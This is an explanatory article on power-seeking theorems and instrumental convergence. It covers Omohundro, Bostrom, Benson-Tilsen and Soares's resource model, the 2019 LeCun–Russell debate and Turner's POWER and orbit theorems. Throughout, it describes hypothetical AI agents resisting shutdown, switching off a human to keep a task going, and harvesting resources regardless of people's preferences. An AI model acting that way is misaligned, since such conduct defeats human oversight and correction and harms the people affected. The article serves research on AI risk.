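# Power-seeking theorems and the case for AI risk without an intelligence explosion

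## Why agents with different goals might all seek power, and why the risk argument came to rest on that claim

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about the best way to act in simplified models of decision-making. Alexander Turner and several co-authors proved the best-known ones between 2019 and 2021. They showed that in certain models, an agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) does best by avoiding shutdown and keeping its options open, for most of the goals it could be given. Writers who think advanced AI could take control away from humanity have cited the theorems as formal support for an older, informal argument that machines with very different purposes would all have reason to pursue some of the same means, especially survival and resources.

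### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro gave the informal argument its usual form. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program in these behaviors. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so a plan that allows shutdown scores badly by the robot's own standard. Resources matter for a similar reason. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, listed space, time, free energy and matter as things that help with almost any goal. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The argument is simple enough that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, according to Omohundro (2016), *The Basic AI Drives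 in One Sentence*.

Money is an everyday example of something useful for many goals. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to emigrate both have reason to save, so one can predict the saving without knowing which goal a person has. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, apply the example to a machine whose goal is to prove theorems. It could also use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs.

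The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its name. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the definition that most later writers quote: an instrumental value (something worth having as a means) is convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of realising the agent's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such values, and critics later attacked the inference from usefulness to pursuit itself. He listed five of these values: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. He thought "drive" a misleading word for them because it suggests an inner urge. People with many different aims file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with those aims, but nobody says they have a drive to file.

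Convergence alone does not predict catastrophe. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes it as a claim about a default tendency and identifies two further premises that the risk argument needs. The first is that developers cannot be very confident, before they release a system, that training has removed the tendency. The second is that an agent with superhuman abilities that values power as a means would endanger humanity. The first premise draws on another of Bostrom's theses, orthogonality, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

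### What an intelligence explosion did for the argument

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which build better ones still, and in a short time the leading system is far ahead of everyone and everything else. In this scenario, a single mistake is enough to cause disaster, because if the leading system has a harmful goal, nobody could stop it.

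Without an intelligence explosion, there are many AI systems, which different companies have built for different jobs, and no system has an overwhelming lead. Some will have faulty goals. But if the faults are unrelated (one system flatters its users, another overspends its budget), the damage stays scattered, and people can repair it case by case with the help of the systems that work. The argument that humanity could lose control in such a world therefore needs a reason to expect separately built systems to go wrong in the same direction. Instrumental convergence provides one: whatever its goal, each system would gain from having more resources and from being harder for people to switch off. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI later based its case on this idea. Bales and colleagues treat the argument from power-seeking as separate from the argument from runaway progress. They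 also describe ways AI systems could gain power without surpassing every human mind. Capable systems could become very numerous because software is easy to copy, and people may hand control to them because they are useful, as armies might with drones.

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom wrote mainly about this crowded world. Omohundro assumed systems that rewrite themselves, and he argued that self-improvement would push them towards behaving like the rational agents of economic theory. Bostrom's strongest case for unlimited resource acquisition concerned a "singleton", an agent without serious rivals. Among agents of similar power, he conceded, gathering more resources may not be worthwhile, and the presence of possible rivals complicates the reasoning in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend". The chess robot has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it cannot improve itself and has rivals.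 Its reason to seize everything within reach is much less secure when others can retaliate, and agents that all want the same resources compete with one another.

### The first formal model

In 2016 two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, tried to put mathematics behind what had until then been an argument in prose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, described a toy universe made up of n separate regions, each of which is in some state at each moment. The agent holds a stock of resources. At every step it divides some or all of the stock among the regions and takes one action in each, and the resources it has allotted to a region determine which actions are open to it there. Actions can use resources up or produce new ones. When the process halts, a utility function, which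 assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent values it, adds up the value of the regions' final states:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy makes this sum largest.

Suppose now that the agent is indifferent to region i, so that Uᵢ is the same number whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares called a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources and returns whatever resources it used, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them. Their first theorem says that if a cheap lunch in region i is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes a resource-producing action there. This is a weak result, since leaving the region alone may be just as good. The second theorem says that if the resources harvested from region i would let the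 agent do better in the other regions than it could without additional resources, then every optimal strategy harvests region i. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from the region does worse elsewhere, and the agent loses nothing it values by harvesting. A third theorem extends this conclusion to an agent that cares a little about region i, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the agent could lose inside the region.

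Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated this with a "Bit Universe". Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X, and it can spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is a weighted count of the 1s, with one weight for each region. If one region has a weight of zero and there are at least m zeros elsewhere for the agent to improve, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in the neglected region, or all but one. If the region has a positive weight, the agent turns its cells into 1s or burns them, and at most one 0 survives. Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked the reader to imagine people living in that region, with their own preferences about how the cells should be set. The agent's utility gives those preferences no weight in either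 case.

They also used the model to answer earlier optimists. Some had argued that a powerful machine would trade with humans, but in the model an agent trades only while trading brings in more resources than seizing them would. Others had argued that it would ignore humans because space holds so much more energy than Earth. In the model, the agent would still strip Earth unless doing so used up more resources than it yielded, which they thought implausible because sunlight alone delivers about ten million joules per square metre of land each day.

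Benson-Tilsen and Soares were open about their model's limits. Their agent literally maximises utility, which requires something close to omniscience, and the model doesn't show when a system with ordinary limitations would start to behave this way. The model also puts walls between regions of space that don't exist in reality. The agent stands outside its universe, so nothing in it can damage the agent unless the modeller adds a special rule under which certain states take away its actions. Self-preservation, the first item on most lists of convergent goals, enters the model only through that rule. Rival agents appear only as part of the environment whose behaviour the agent predicts. Tarsney adds that such specific assumptions about the environment can lend only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations. The theorems also show only what follows if a given utility function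 meets their conditions, not how many utility functions do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that "most agents" would have a strong incentive to gather resources, but "most" was their interpretation and not part of the proof.

### The 2019 exchange and the coffee robot

The disagreement reached a wider public on 26 September 2019, when *Scientific American* published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion piece by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. Zador and LeCun (2019) argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in primate history. They held that intelligence is an ability to pursue goals and does not supply any. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so they concluded that "intelligence and survival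 are decoupled".

LeCun posted the piece on Facebook, where a commenter objected that survival and power are useful for almost any goal. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, followed with an example. He wrote that it is trivial to construct a toy MDP in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution is for the robot to press the button, even though the model contains no hatred or survival instinct. Ben Pace preserved the thread in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

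Turner's theorems are about Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP is a model with a set of states, actions that move the agent between states (sometimes by chance), and a reward, which is a number attached to each state. Russell's example can be written as an MDP with five states, though he gave no figures and the ones here are invented. In the first state, *start*, the robot shares a room with the human and has two actions. *Walk* leads to *coffee* with probability 0.9 and to *off* with probability 0.1. *Press* leads to *alone*, where nobody can interfere, and from there the robot is certain to reach *coffee*. After *coffee* comes *done*. Both *off* and *done* are terminal states, which the robot can never leave. The reward is 1 at *coffee* and 0 everywhere else.

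A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Here only *start* offers a choice, so there are two policies to compare. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the discount rate, is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Walking at once earns 0.9γ on average. Pressing first earns γ², because the coffee is then certain but comes one step later. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more on average, so pressing is optimal when γ is above 0.9. At γ = 0.99, pressing earns about 0.98 and walking 0.89. At γ = 0.8, pressing earns 0.64 and walking 0.72, so walking is optimal. Russell had said that the robot would press the button however small the risk of shutdown. That is true without discounting, but with discounting it holds only if γ is close enough to 1.

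LeCun first replied that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. This is correct in the model, where nothing that happens after *coffee* affects the reward, but the human was in danger before that point. Most of his other replies did not concern the mathematics. He wrote that nobody would be stupid enough to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, any more than people build cars without brakes. He also argued that designers could correct an objective if it caused trouble, and that a specialised machine could defeat one that had gone wrong. Russell pointed to Facebook itself, which had set its platform to maximise clicks and later dropped that objective. He took this as proof that capable people do put the wrong objective into powerful systems, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of noticing a bad side effect and fixing it.

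Zador questioned whether switching off the human was optimal in Russell's example. He argued that the attack would be risky because humans might retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as a force field around its off switch. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing everyone is optimal have a probability close to zero. Russell answered that pressing the button is optimal in the MDP as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, tried to mediate. He summarised the dispute as one about whether people can handle badly specified objectives, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success where Russell was not.

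Russell was right on the narrow point that a machine without a survival instinct can still have reasons to survive, and the opinion piece contained no answer to that. But his example used one environment and one reward function (the assignment of rewards to states), both of which he chose. If he had put the single unit of reward on *off* instead of *coffee*, the robot would never press the button, because pressing it would remove its only chance of reaching *off*. Zador was in effect asking how typical Russell's case is, and a single example cannot settle that.

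In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cite Zador and LeCun's opinion piece for the possibility that such worries merely reflect "the anthropomorphization of AI systems", though Zador and LeCun do not use that word. They offer their theory as a way to clarify the discussion. Turner later returned to the Facebook thread in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, written under his online name, TurnTrout. He found good points on both sides and a great deal of confusion. He thought the participants should have specified an environment and their beliefs about which objective the agent might have, and then argued about the probability that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to do it.

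## The first theorem, 2019–2020: power as average success over random rewards

Russell had picked his robot's reward function by hand, but Turner drew reward functions at random and asked how often the best policy would keep the agent's options open. His first paper on the question, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, came out in December 2019. He was the sole author of this earliest version, which he and his colleagues later renamed *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. He announced it on the forum LessWrong in a post titled "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs". After two other researchers showed him that he was reading too much into his main theorem, he rewrote the post and retitled it *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*.

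### What POWER measures

Turner started from an ordinary sense of power, the ability to achieve goals in general. Money usually adds to that ability, but it would do little for someone living alone near Alpha Centauri, so what counts as a resource depends on where the agent is.

To turn this into a number, suppose that nobody knows the agent's goal. Pick a state, draw a reward function at random, and work out the most reward that an optimal agent could collect from that state onward. Then do the same for every other reward function that might have come up, and take the average. A state with a high average is a good place to be for many goals. Turner writes the resulting measure in capitals, as POWER, to separate it from the everyday idea. By 2020 the definition had this form:

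POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × (V*avg(s, γ) − E[X])

Here s is the state and γ is the discount rate. Each state's reward is an independent draw of X, a random number between 0 and 1. E[X] is the average of X, which is 1/2 if all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. V*avg(s, γ) is the discounted reward that an optimal agent collects starting from s, averaged over all the reward functions that the draws could produce.

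That average includes the reward at s itself, which the agent receives whatever it does next. Because this reward reflects no control, the formula subtracts its average, E[X]. The remaining rewards come from later steps and have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the formula multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to make them add up to 1. POWER is therefore an average reward per step, always between 0 and 1, and can be compared across agents that discount the future differently.

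In a dead end, or terminal state, with reward r, the agent collects r at every step, for a discounted total of r/(1 − γ). With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average total is (1/2)/(1 − γ). Subtracting the state's own average reward of 1/2 leaves (1/2) × γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives the dead end a POWER of 1/2.

If a state has two exits, each leading to a place where the agent stays for good, an optimal agent goes to whichever place has the higher reward. Its average total is 1/2 for the current state plus γ/(1 − γ) times the expected value of the larger of two draws. The same subtraction and scaling leave only that expected value. The larger draw is below a number x only if both draws are, which happens with probability x², so its average is 2/3. The state therefore has a POWER of 2/3. With k places to stay, POWER is k/(k + 1), the expected maximum of k draws,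 and the dead end is the case k = 1. In the announcement, Turner uses a choice between eating candy, eating chocolate and hugging a friend, which gives 3/4. Each extra option raises POWER by less than the one before, and going from nine places to ten adds less than 0.01.

Delay lowers POWER. In another published example, one state offers an immediate choice between two places to stay, and a second offers a choice among three after a one-step wait. The first has a POWER of 2/3. The second has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4, because the agent has no control over the first step but can choose freely among the three options afterwards. The second state has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3, so which position is more powerful depends on how much the agent values the future. Turner illustrates this with two flatmates, one of whom picks today's ice cream shop while the other decides where they will live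 next year.

The definition also assumes an agent that always finds the best policy, which can give odd results. Some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a variant that measures what an agent can achieve with the policies it knows about. In their example, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the five terminal states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. The 2019 and 2020 theorems use the original definition.

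### What Turner claimed in 2019

POWER rates states. To say what agents tend to do, Turner needed a second quantity, the probability that an action is optimal when the reward function comes from a random draw. He called an action instrumentally convergent if it was more likely to be optimal than the alternative. (Andrew Critch, who became a co-author, objected that nothing in the definition converges. Turner tried "robustly instrumental" for a while, but the name didn't catch on.)

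The two quantities often go together. Suppose the agent can eat the candy now or wait, and only after waiting can it choose between chocolate and a hug. If γ is close to 0, only the next step matters. *Candy* and *wait* are equally likely to have the higher reward, so each is optimal for half of reward functions. If γ is close to 1, nearly all the reward comes from the place where the agent ends up. Each of the three places is equally likely to be the best, and two of them require waiting, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

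Turner proved more generally that, for agents that discount the future very little, the chance that an optimal agent ends up in some group of terminal states equals that group's share of all the terminal states it can reach. He applied this to Tic-Tac-Toe, with random rewards on the board positions in place of the usual reward for winning. In one position, five moves end the game immediately and a sixth leaves five other endings open. All ten endings are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the sixth move is optimal for half of all reward functions and each of the other five for a tenth. The same reasoning favors staying alive in Pac-Man, where death leads to a single "game over" screen and survival leaves thousands of other outcomes reachable.

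These results concern particular kinds of models, but the central theorem of Turner's first version was meant to link power and convergence in general. He divided the POWER of a state into contributions, one for each course of action that is optimal for some reward function. A course's contribution is the probability that it is optimal, multiplied by the average reward it earns when it is. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, this average lies between 1/2 and 1, so one course's average is at most twice another's. If one set of courses contributes 100 times as much POWER as another, it is therefore at least 50 times as likely to contain the optimal course.

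The paper concluded from this that optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources and generally avoid deactivation. It described as "malign" the farsighted optimal policies of most real-world reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Turner didn't expect anyone to build powerful agents with randomly chosen goals, but he worried that if a random reward function usually leads to such behavior, developers need a specific reason to believe that theirs won't.

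### The correction

Rohin Shah, who later became Turner's co-author, and Vanessa Kosoy noticed a problem with Turner's interpretation of the central theorem. By the end of December 2019, Turner had published a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. He knew of no error in the proofs, but he wrote that one of the links he had drawn between power and convergence was "a bit tautological" because both sides depended on the same quantity.

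A shop's accounts have the same structure. The revenue from each product is the number sold multiplied by the price. If no price is more than twice any other, a product that brings in 100 times as much revenue as another must have sold at least 50 times as many units. But nobody could use this to predict sales, because calculating the revenue requires knowing the sales. Similarly, the POWER contribution of a course of action already contains the probability that the course is optimal, so a researcher can't use shutdown's small contribution to predict whether agents will avoid it.

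The correction shows that agents don't always head for the reachable state with the most POWER. This rules out a theorem that would have been useful, because one can calculate a state's POWER without first working out where an agent would go. In the correction's example, which Shah suggested, a school leaver can go to college, which opens two careers, or to trade school, which opens a third. College is still possible after trade school, so trade school gives access to all three careers and has more POWER. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two thirds of people should go straight to college, because trade school would only delay them.

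Turner announced that he would soften the language of his original post. He kept the claims about Pac-Man and Tic-Tac-Toe, but only for agents that discount the future very little. He still thought there was a good chance of proving that, given their starting point, agents tend to seek states that give them more control. Turner had already given a similar warning in the first version of the paper. He wrote that an agent dropped into a model without knowing its goal should choose the state with the most POWER, but that an agent with a fixed starting point may have a more direct route to what it wants. He had not applied that caution to his conclusions about resources and shutdown.

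### Seeking POWER can be a detour

The hoped-for theorem is false. In appendix B of the later paper, Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent can go north or northeast. North leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and northeast to one with 2/3, so going north seeks more POWER. But north is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, and northeast for 2/3. These figures assume uniform rewards and the limit as γ approaches 1.

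A model with four states can produce these numbers. From *start*, the agent can go to A or B. At A it can stay or move on to B. At B it can stay or move on to C, where it must remain. From A, the agent can settle in any of three states, so A's POWER is 3/4. From B it can settle in either of two, so B's POWER is 2/3. Each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward. If A has it, the agent should go to A and stay. If B or C has it, the agent should go straight to B, because going through A would delay its arrival by a step. So A is the right first move in one case out of three, even though the agent has more options from A than from B.

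POWER measures how good a position is for someone who doesn't yet know the goal, but an optimal agent knows its goal from the start. It gains nothing from options it will never use, so it won't go out of its way to keep them. Turner compares this to the way people earn money in order to spend it. An agent that prioritized POWER at every step might stay forever in a state with many exits, and very few reward functions make that the best plan.

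The counterexample weakens the claim about shutdown less. If A were a dead end representing shutdown, the agent could not pass through it to reach any other state, so going there would be optimal only if A itself had the highest reward. With n terminal states, that happens for one reward function in n when γ is close enough to 1. In 2020, Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the general claim with conditions under which the action with more POWER is also more likely to be optimal. One condition applies when γ is close to 1 and depends on how many long-run outcomes each action leaves available. The other applies at every discount rate but places stricter requirements on the model. Everything the agent could do after the first action must have a counterpart after the second, and the second must also leave at least one additional option.

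Whether a model meets these conditions depends on what the agent can do in it. For example, driving to the nearest airport is a good first step towards most places on Earth, but someone whose jet can take off from anywhere has no reason to go there.

### Identical draws for every state

All these results relied on Turner drawing each state's reward from the same distribution, with no draw affecting another. Such draws are called independent and identically distributed, or IID. Every terminal state therefore has the same chance of being the best, so one can count states instead of calculating probabilities.

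Even with IID rewards, counting doesn't always show which action is more likely to be optimal. In one small model from the 2020 version, two actions are equally likely to be optimal if all rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely. But if high rewards are more common than low ones, so that a reward falls below x with probability x², the first action is optimal about 54 per cent of the time at γ = 1/2, even though the states and the moves between them are the same.

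The early theorems don't apply without the IID assumption. If only *candy* can ever carry a reward, the best plan is to eat the candy at once, however many options waiting would leave open. Turner conceded in the first version that he "could not prove much of interest" without the assumption, because a suitably tailored distribution could make any part of a model count as instrumentally convergent. In the rewritten announcement he added that he did not expect rewards in realistic tasks to be IID. The designer of Russell's coffee robot, for example, would reward every state in which the coffee has arrived and no others, and drawing each state's reward independently would almost never produce that pattern.

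Someone who doubted that AI systems would resist shutdown could therefore reply that Turner had built the conclusion into his choice of distribution. In July 2021 he added a note to the announcement saying that the theorems no longer needed the assumption. The new versions start from any reward function and count the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states.

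## The 2021 theorem: counting rearranged reward functions

Turner and colleagues presented the new theorems in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They still wanted to show that more goals favor keeping options open than closing them off. "More" is hard to define here because a state's reward can be any number, so there are infinitely many reward functions. In 2019 Turner dealt with this by drawing rewards at random. In 2021 the team instead sorted reward functions into finite groups. All the functions in a group use the same rewards but assign them to states differently, so one can count how many favor each option.

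### Six arrangements of three rewards

The smallest useful example appeared a year later. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reduced the game of Pac-Man to three possible endings. Pac-Man stands next to a ghost. If he goes left, he dies. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. The agent controlling him cares only about the ending and picks the one with the highest utility. Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign them:

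| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |

Death is the best ending in two of the six arrangements, and a fruit is best in the other four. This split is the same for any three different utilities.

We can also show, without listing all six arrangements, that survival must do at least as well as death. If death is best in an arrangement, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, so the agent goes right. This turns the first row into the second and the fourth row into the fifth. Two different arrangements can never turn into the same one, because a second swap restores the original. Every arrangement that favors death therefore has its own partner that favors survival. But not every arrangement that favors survival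 has a partner that favors death. In the third row the apple is best, and the swap gives the sixth row, where the apple is still best. All the 2021 theorems use this kind of pairing.

Going right is best more often than dying because it leaves two endings available, while dying is a single ending. This doesn't depend on death being bad, since the cherry is also best in only two of the six arrangements.

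### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. The table above lists one orbit. If a model has n states, all with different rewards, the orbit has n! members, which is 6 for three states and about 3.6 million for ten. If some rewards are equal, it has fewer.

Russell's reward function for the coffee robot puts one unit of reward on *coffee* and nothing on the other four states, so its orbit has five members, one for each state that could hold the unit. With the invented probabilities from earlier and γ = 0.99, the robot should press the button that switches off the human if the unit is on *coffee* or *done*, because it is then certain to reach that state. If the unit is on *alone*, pressing is the only way to get there. If it is on *off*, the robot should walk, because the human might then switch it off. If it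 is on *start*, the robot collects it before doing anything, so the choice doesn't matter. Pressing is therefore better for three members of the orbit and walking for one.

The formal definition compares two quantities, f₁ and f₂, such as the POWER of two different states (the average reward an optimal agent could collect from each). Turner and colleagues say that f₁ is at least as large as f₂ for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit,

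(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂)

They compare this to a vote. Each member of the orbit votes for the option it scores higher and abstains if it scores the two equally. "Most" means that the first option doesn't lose the vote in any orbit.

This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of the word, because it allows equal numbers of each orbit's members to favor each option. It implies that the first option is at least as good as the second for at least half of each orbit. Among the members for which one option is strictly better, at least half also favor the first, but there may be few such members. If the three utilities in the Pac-Man example are 10, 10 and 0, there are only three arrangements. Death ties with a fruit in two of them and a fruit is strictly better in the third, so one arrangement favors survival and none favors death.

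Two identical options satisfy the definition in both directions. Each theorem therefore has a second part for cases where one side has an additional option that is the unique best choice for some reward function. In those cases the reverse claim is false, so in at least one orbit, more reward functions favor the side with more options than favor the other side. This doesn't have to be true of every orbit. If every state has the same reward, for example, the orbit has one member and no option is better than any other.

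The definition compares only two options at a time, so two comparisons don't necessarily combine into a ranking of three. Suppose an orbit has four members, two of which rate B above A while the other two rate C above B. Both comparisons would then hold for "most" members, even if no member rated C above B and B above A. Turner and colleagues make this point in a footnote because one of their examples could lead readers to assume otherwise.

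The definition also covers someone who is unsure of the agent's goal and so has a probability distribution over reward functions. One can rearrange a distribution in the same way as a single function. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the reward is on *coffee* becomes, in one rearrangement, 90 per cent sure that it is on *off*. The IID draws of the earlier papers treat all states alike, so rearranging them changes nothing. The orbit then has only one member, and the comparison must hold for it. If the person knows exactly which reward function the agent has, the theorems still apply, but only to the orbit as a whole, not to that function in particular.

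The theorems support only limited conclusions about a particular system. They give every member of the orbit the same weight, and they don't establish whether the reward function somebody actually writes down belongs to the majority. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be more likely than others in practice.

### When one set of options contains a copy of another

Pac-Man's agent cared only about how the game ended. Most agents in a Markov decision process also collect rewards along the way, so comparing their options means comparing whole courses of action. Turner and colleagues describe each course of action by how much time the agent spends in each state, with later visits counting for less. They call this a visit distribution. For a given policy and starting point, the entry for state s is

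f(s) = P(in s at step 0) + γ × P(in s at step 1) + γ² × P(in s at step 2) + …

If Pac-Man dies on his first move, the starting state has an entry of 1 and death has an entry of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the entries are 1 and 9. A policy's total discounted reward is the sum of each entry times that state's reward. The visit distribution depends on the environment and the policy but not on the rewards, so relabeling its states has the same effect on the total as moving the rewards around.

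The paper's main example is a small maze. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or enter a terminal state. The left side has a hallway with doors to two rooms. The agent can stay in the first room indefinitely, but if it enters the second, it has to go back to the first on the next step. The right side has the same layout, except that the agent can stay in either room. The agent has four possible visit distributions if it goes left and six if it goes right.

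Now swap every state on the left with its counterpart on the right. The four left-hand visit distributions turn into four of the six right-hand ones. In the paper's terms, the right side contains a copy of the left. The relabeling has to consist of swaps, so that doing it twice puts everything back. (Mathematicians call such a relabeling an involution.)

The right side has two visit distributions left over. In one, the agent goes straight to the second room and stays. In the other, it spends one step in the first room and then moves to the second for good. This last plan is never the unique best, because its reward is a weighted average of the rewards for settling in the first room and for settling in the second, so one of those must be at least as good. Turner and colleagues call such plans dominated and leave them out of some of their comparisons. Going straight to the second room is not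 dominated, so the right side still has an extra plan when dominated ones are excluded.

POWER gives the same ordering if all rewards between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, and the first room on the right has 2/3. The first room on the left is in between, at 7/12 as γ approaches 1. The second left-hand room adds some value, but the agent can spend at most every other step there.

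### Why the swap reverses the preference

Let A be the smaller set of options and B the larger one, which contains a copy of A. Take a reward function R that favors A, and let R′ be the reward function that results from making the swap. Write best(A, R) for the most that any option in A earns under R. The proof then consists of three comparisons:

best(A, R′) ≤ best(B, R) < best(A, R) ≤ best(B, R′)

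The middle comparison is the assumption that R favors A. The one on the right holds because the rewards move with the states. Whatever the best option in A earns under R, its copy in B earns under R′, and B may contain something better still. The one on the left holds because a second swap undoes the first. Any option in A earns under R′ what its copy in B earns under R, so A can't do better after the swap than B did before it. Together, the three comparisons show that B beats A under R′.

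In the first row of the Pac-Man table, A contains only death and B contains the two fruits. Swapping death and the cherry gives 5 ≤ 5 < 10 ≤ 10.

Each reward function that favors A therefore has a partner that favors B, and no two share a partner, so A can't be favored by more reward functions than B. The same argument works for POWER, with averages in place of single values.

Showing that an action is *optimal* is a little harder, because the action has to beat every other option, not just one. Suppose there is a third option, C. If the swap also moved rewards into C, C might beat both of the others, and the pairing would no longer prove anything. Some of the theorems therefore require the swap to leave the agent's other options unchanged.

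### Results for every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states. Suppose the visit distributions available from one state contain a copy of all the undominated ones available from another. Then, at every discount rate from 0 to 1, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions over reward functions whose rewards stay within fixed limits. If the first state also offers an additional undominated visit distribution, the reverse claim is false for every rate strictly between 0 and 1.

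Proposition 6.9 covers an agent choosing between actions a and b, where the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after b. If the agent can't return to the choice after taking b, then a leads to at least as much POWER as b for most distributions. If the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those two actions (or an equivalent one) at that point, then a is at least as likely as b to be optimal for most distributions. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate, however patient or impatient the agent is.

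Turner gave an example in September 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research hosted by Daniel Filan. Before going to the grocery store, you could call a friend to ask for a ride or to say that you hate them. After the second call, you can still do everything you could have done after the first, except get a ride. Staying on good terms keeps more options open and is at least as good for most goals. The paper has a similar example with a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. A robot that breaks the vase right away loses the options that involve an intact vase and gains no new ones.

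In the same interview Turner called the condition "pretty delicate". One part of the environment has to fit exactly inside the other, including the timing. Adding just two squares of corridor to the Pac-Man example breaks the condition, if an agent that goes right has to cross both before it can choose a fruit. Dying still takes one step, but reaching a fruit now takes three. The visit distribution for eating a cherry now includes two corridor squares that the agent passes through once, so no relabeling can turn the distribution for dying into it, and Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply.

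The majority can even go the other way. Give every state in this longer model a reward of 1, except for a single state with a reward of 0. There are six states, so the orbit has six members:

| State with the reward of 0 | Better choice for an agent that discounts |
|---|---|
| Start | no difference |
| Death | survive |
| First corridor square | die |
| Second corridor square | die |
| Cherry | no difference (the agent takes the apple) |
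| Apple | no difference (the agent takes the cherry) |

Dying is better than surviving under two of the three rearrangements for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because in those two a surviving agent has to pass through the bad square and an agent that dies doesn't. At γ = 0.9, the total reward from dying is 10, and surviving earns 9.1 if the bad square is the first one. The example is artificial, but it shows that having more final states to choose from doesn't guarantee that most rearrangements favor survival when the agent also gets reward along the way.

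### Results for agents that maximize average reward

The rest of the paper's main results are about agents that care only about their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Such an agent ignores anything that happens before it reaches the place where it ends up. In the corridor example, one bad square makes no difference to an average over infinitely many steps. The only member of the orbit with a strict preference is therefore the one where death has a reward of 0, and it favors survival.

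For these agents, Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions (RSDs), which give the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. If the agent settles in one room, that room has a share of 1, and if it moves back and forth between two rooms, each has a share of 1/2. Copies are much easier to find among these long-run outcomes, because the length of the path to an outcome no longer matters.

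Theorem 6.13, the paper's main result, compares two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent could bring about. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and the outcomes in the two sets share no states with the agent's other undominated long-run outcomes. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an optimal outcome. The reverse is false if the larger set has an undominated outcome outside that copy.

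Many environments have the repetitive structure that the theorem needs. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that can move freely among three similar rooms. The places where it could end up in two of the rooms include a copy of the places in the third, so for most reward functions it does at least as well by ending up somewhere in those two rooms. That isn't a bid for power, because the theorem compares only the number of outcomes on each side, and whether the larger side amounts to power depends on what the outcomes are.

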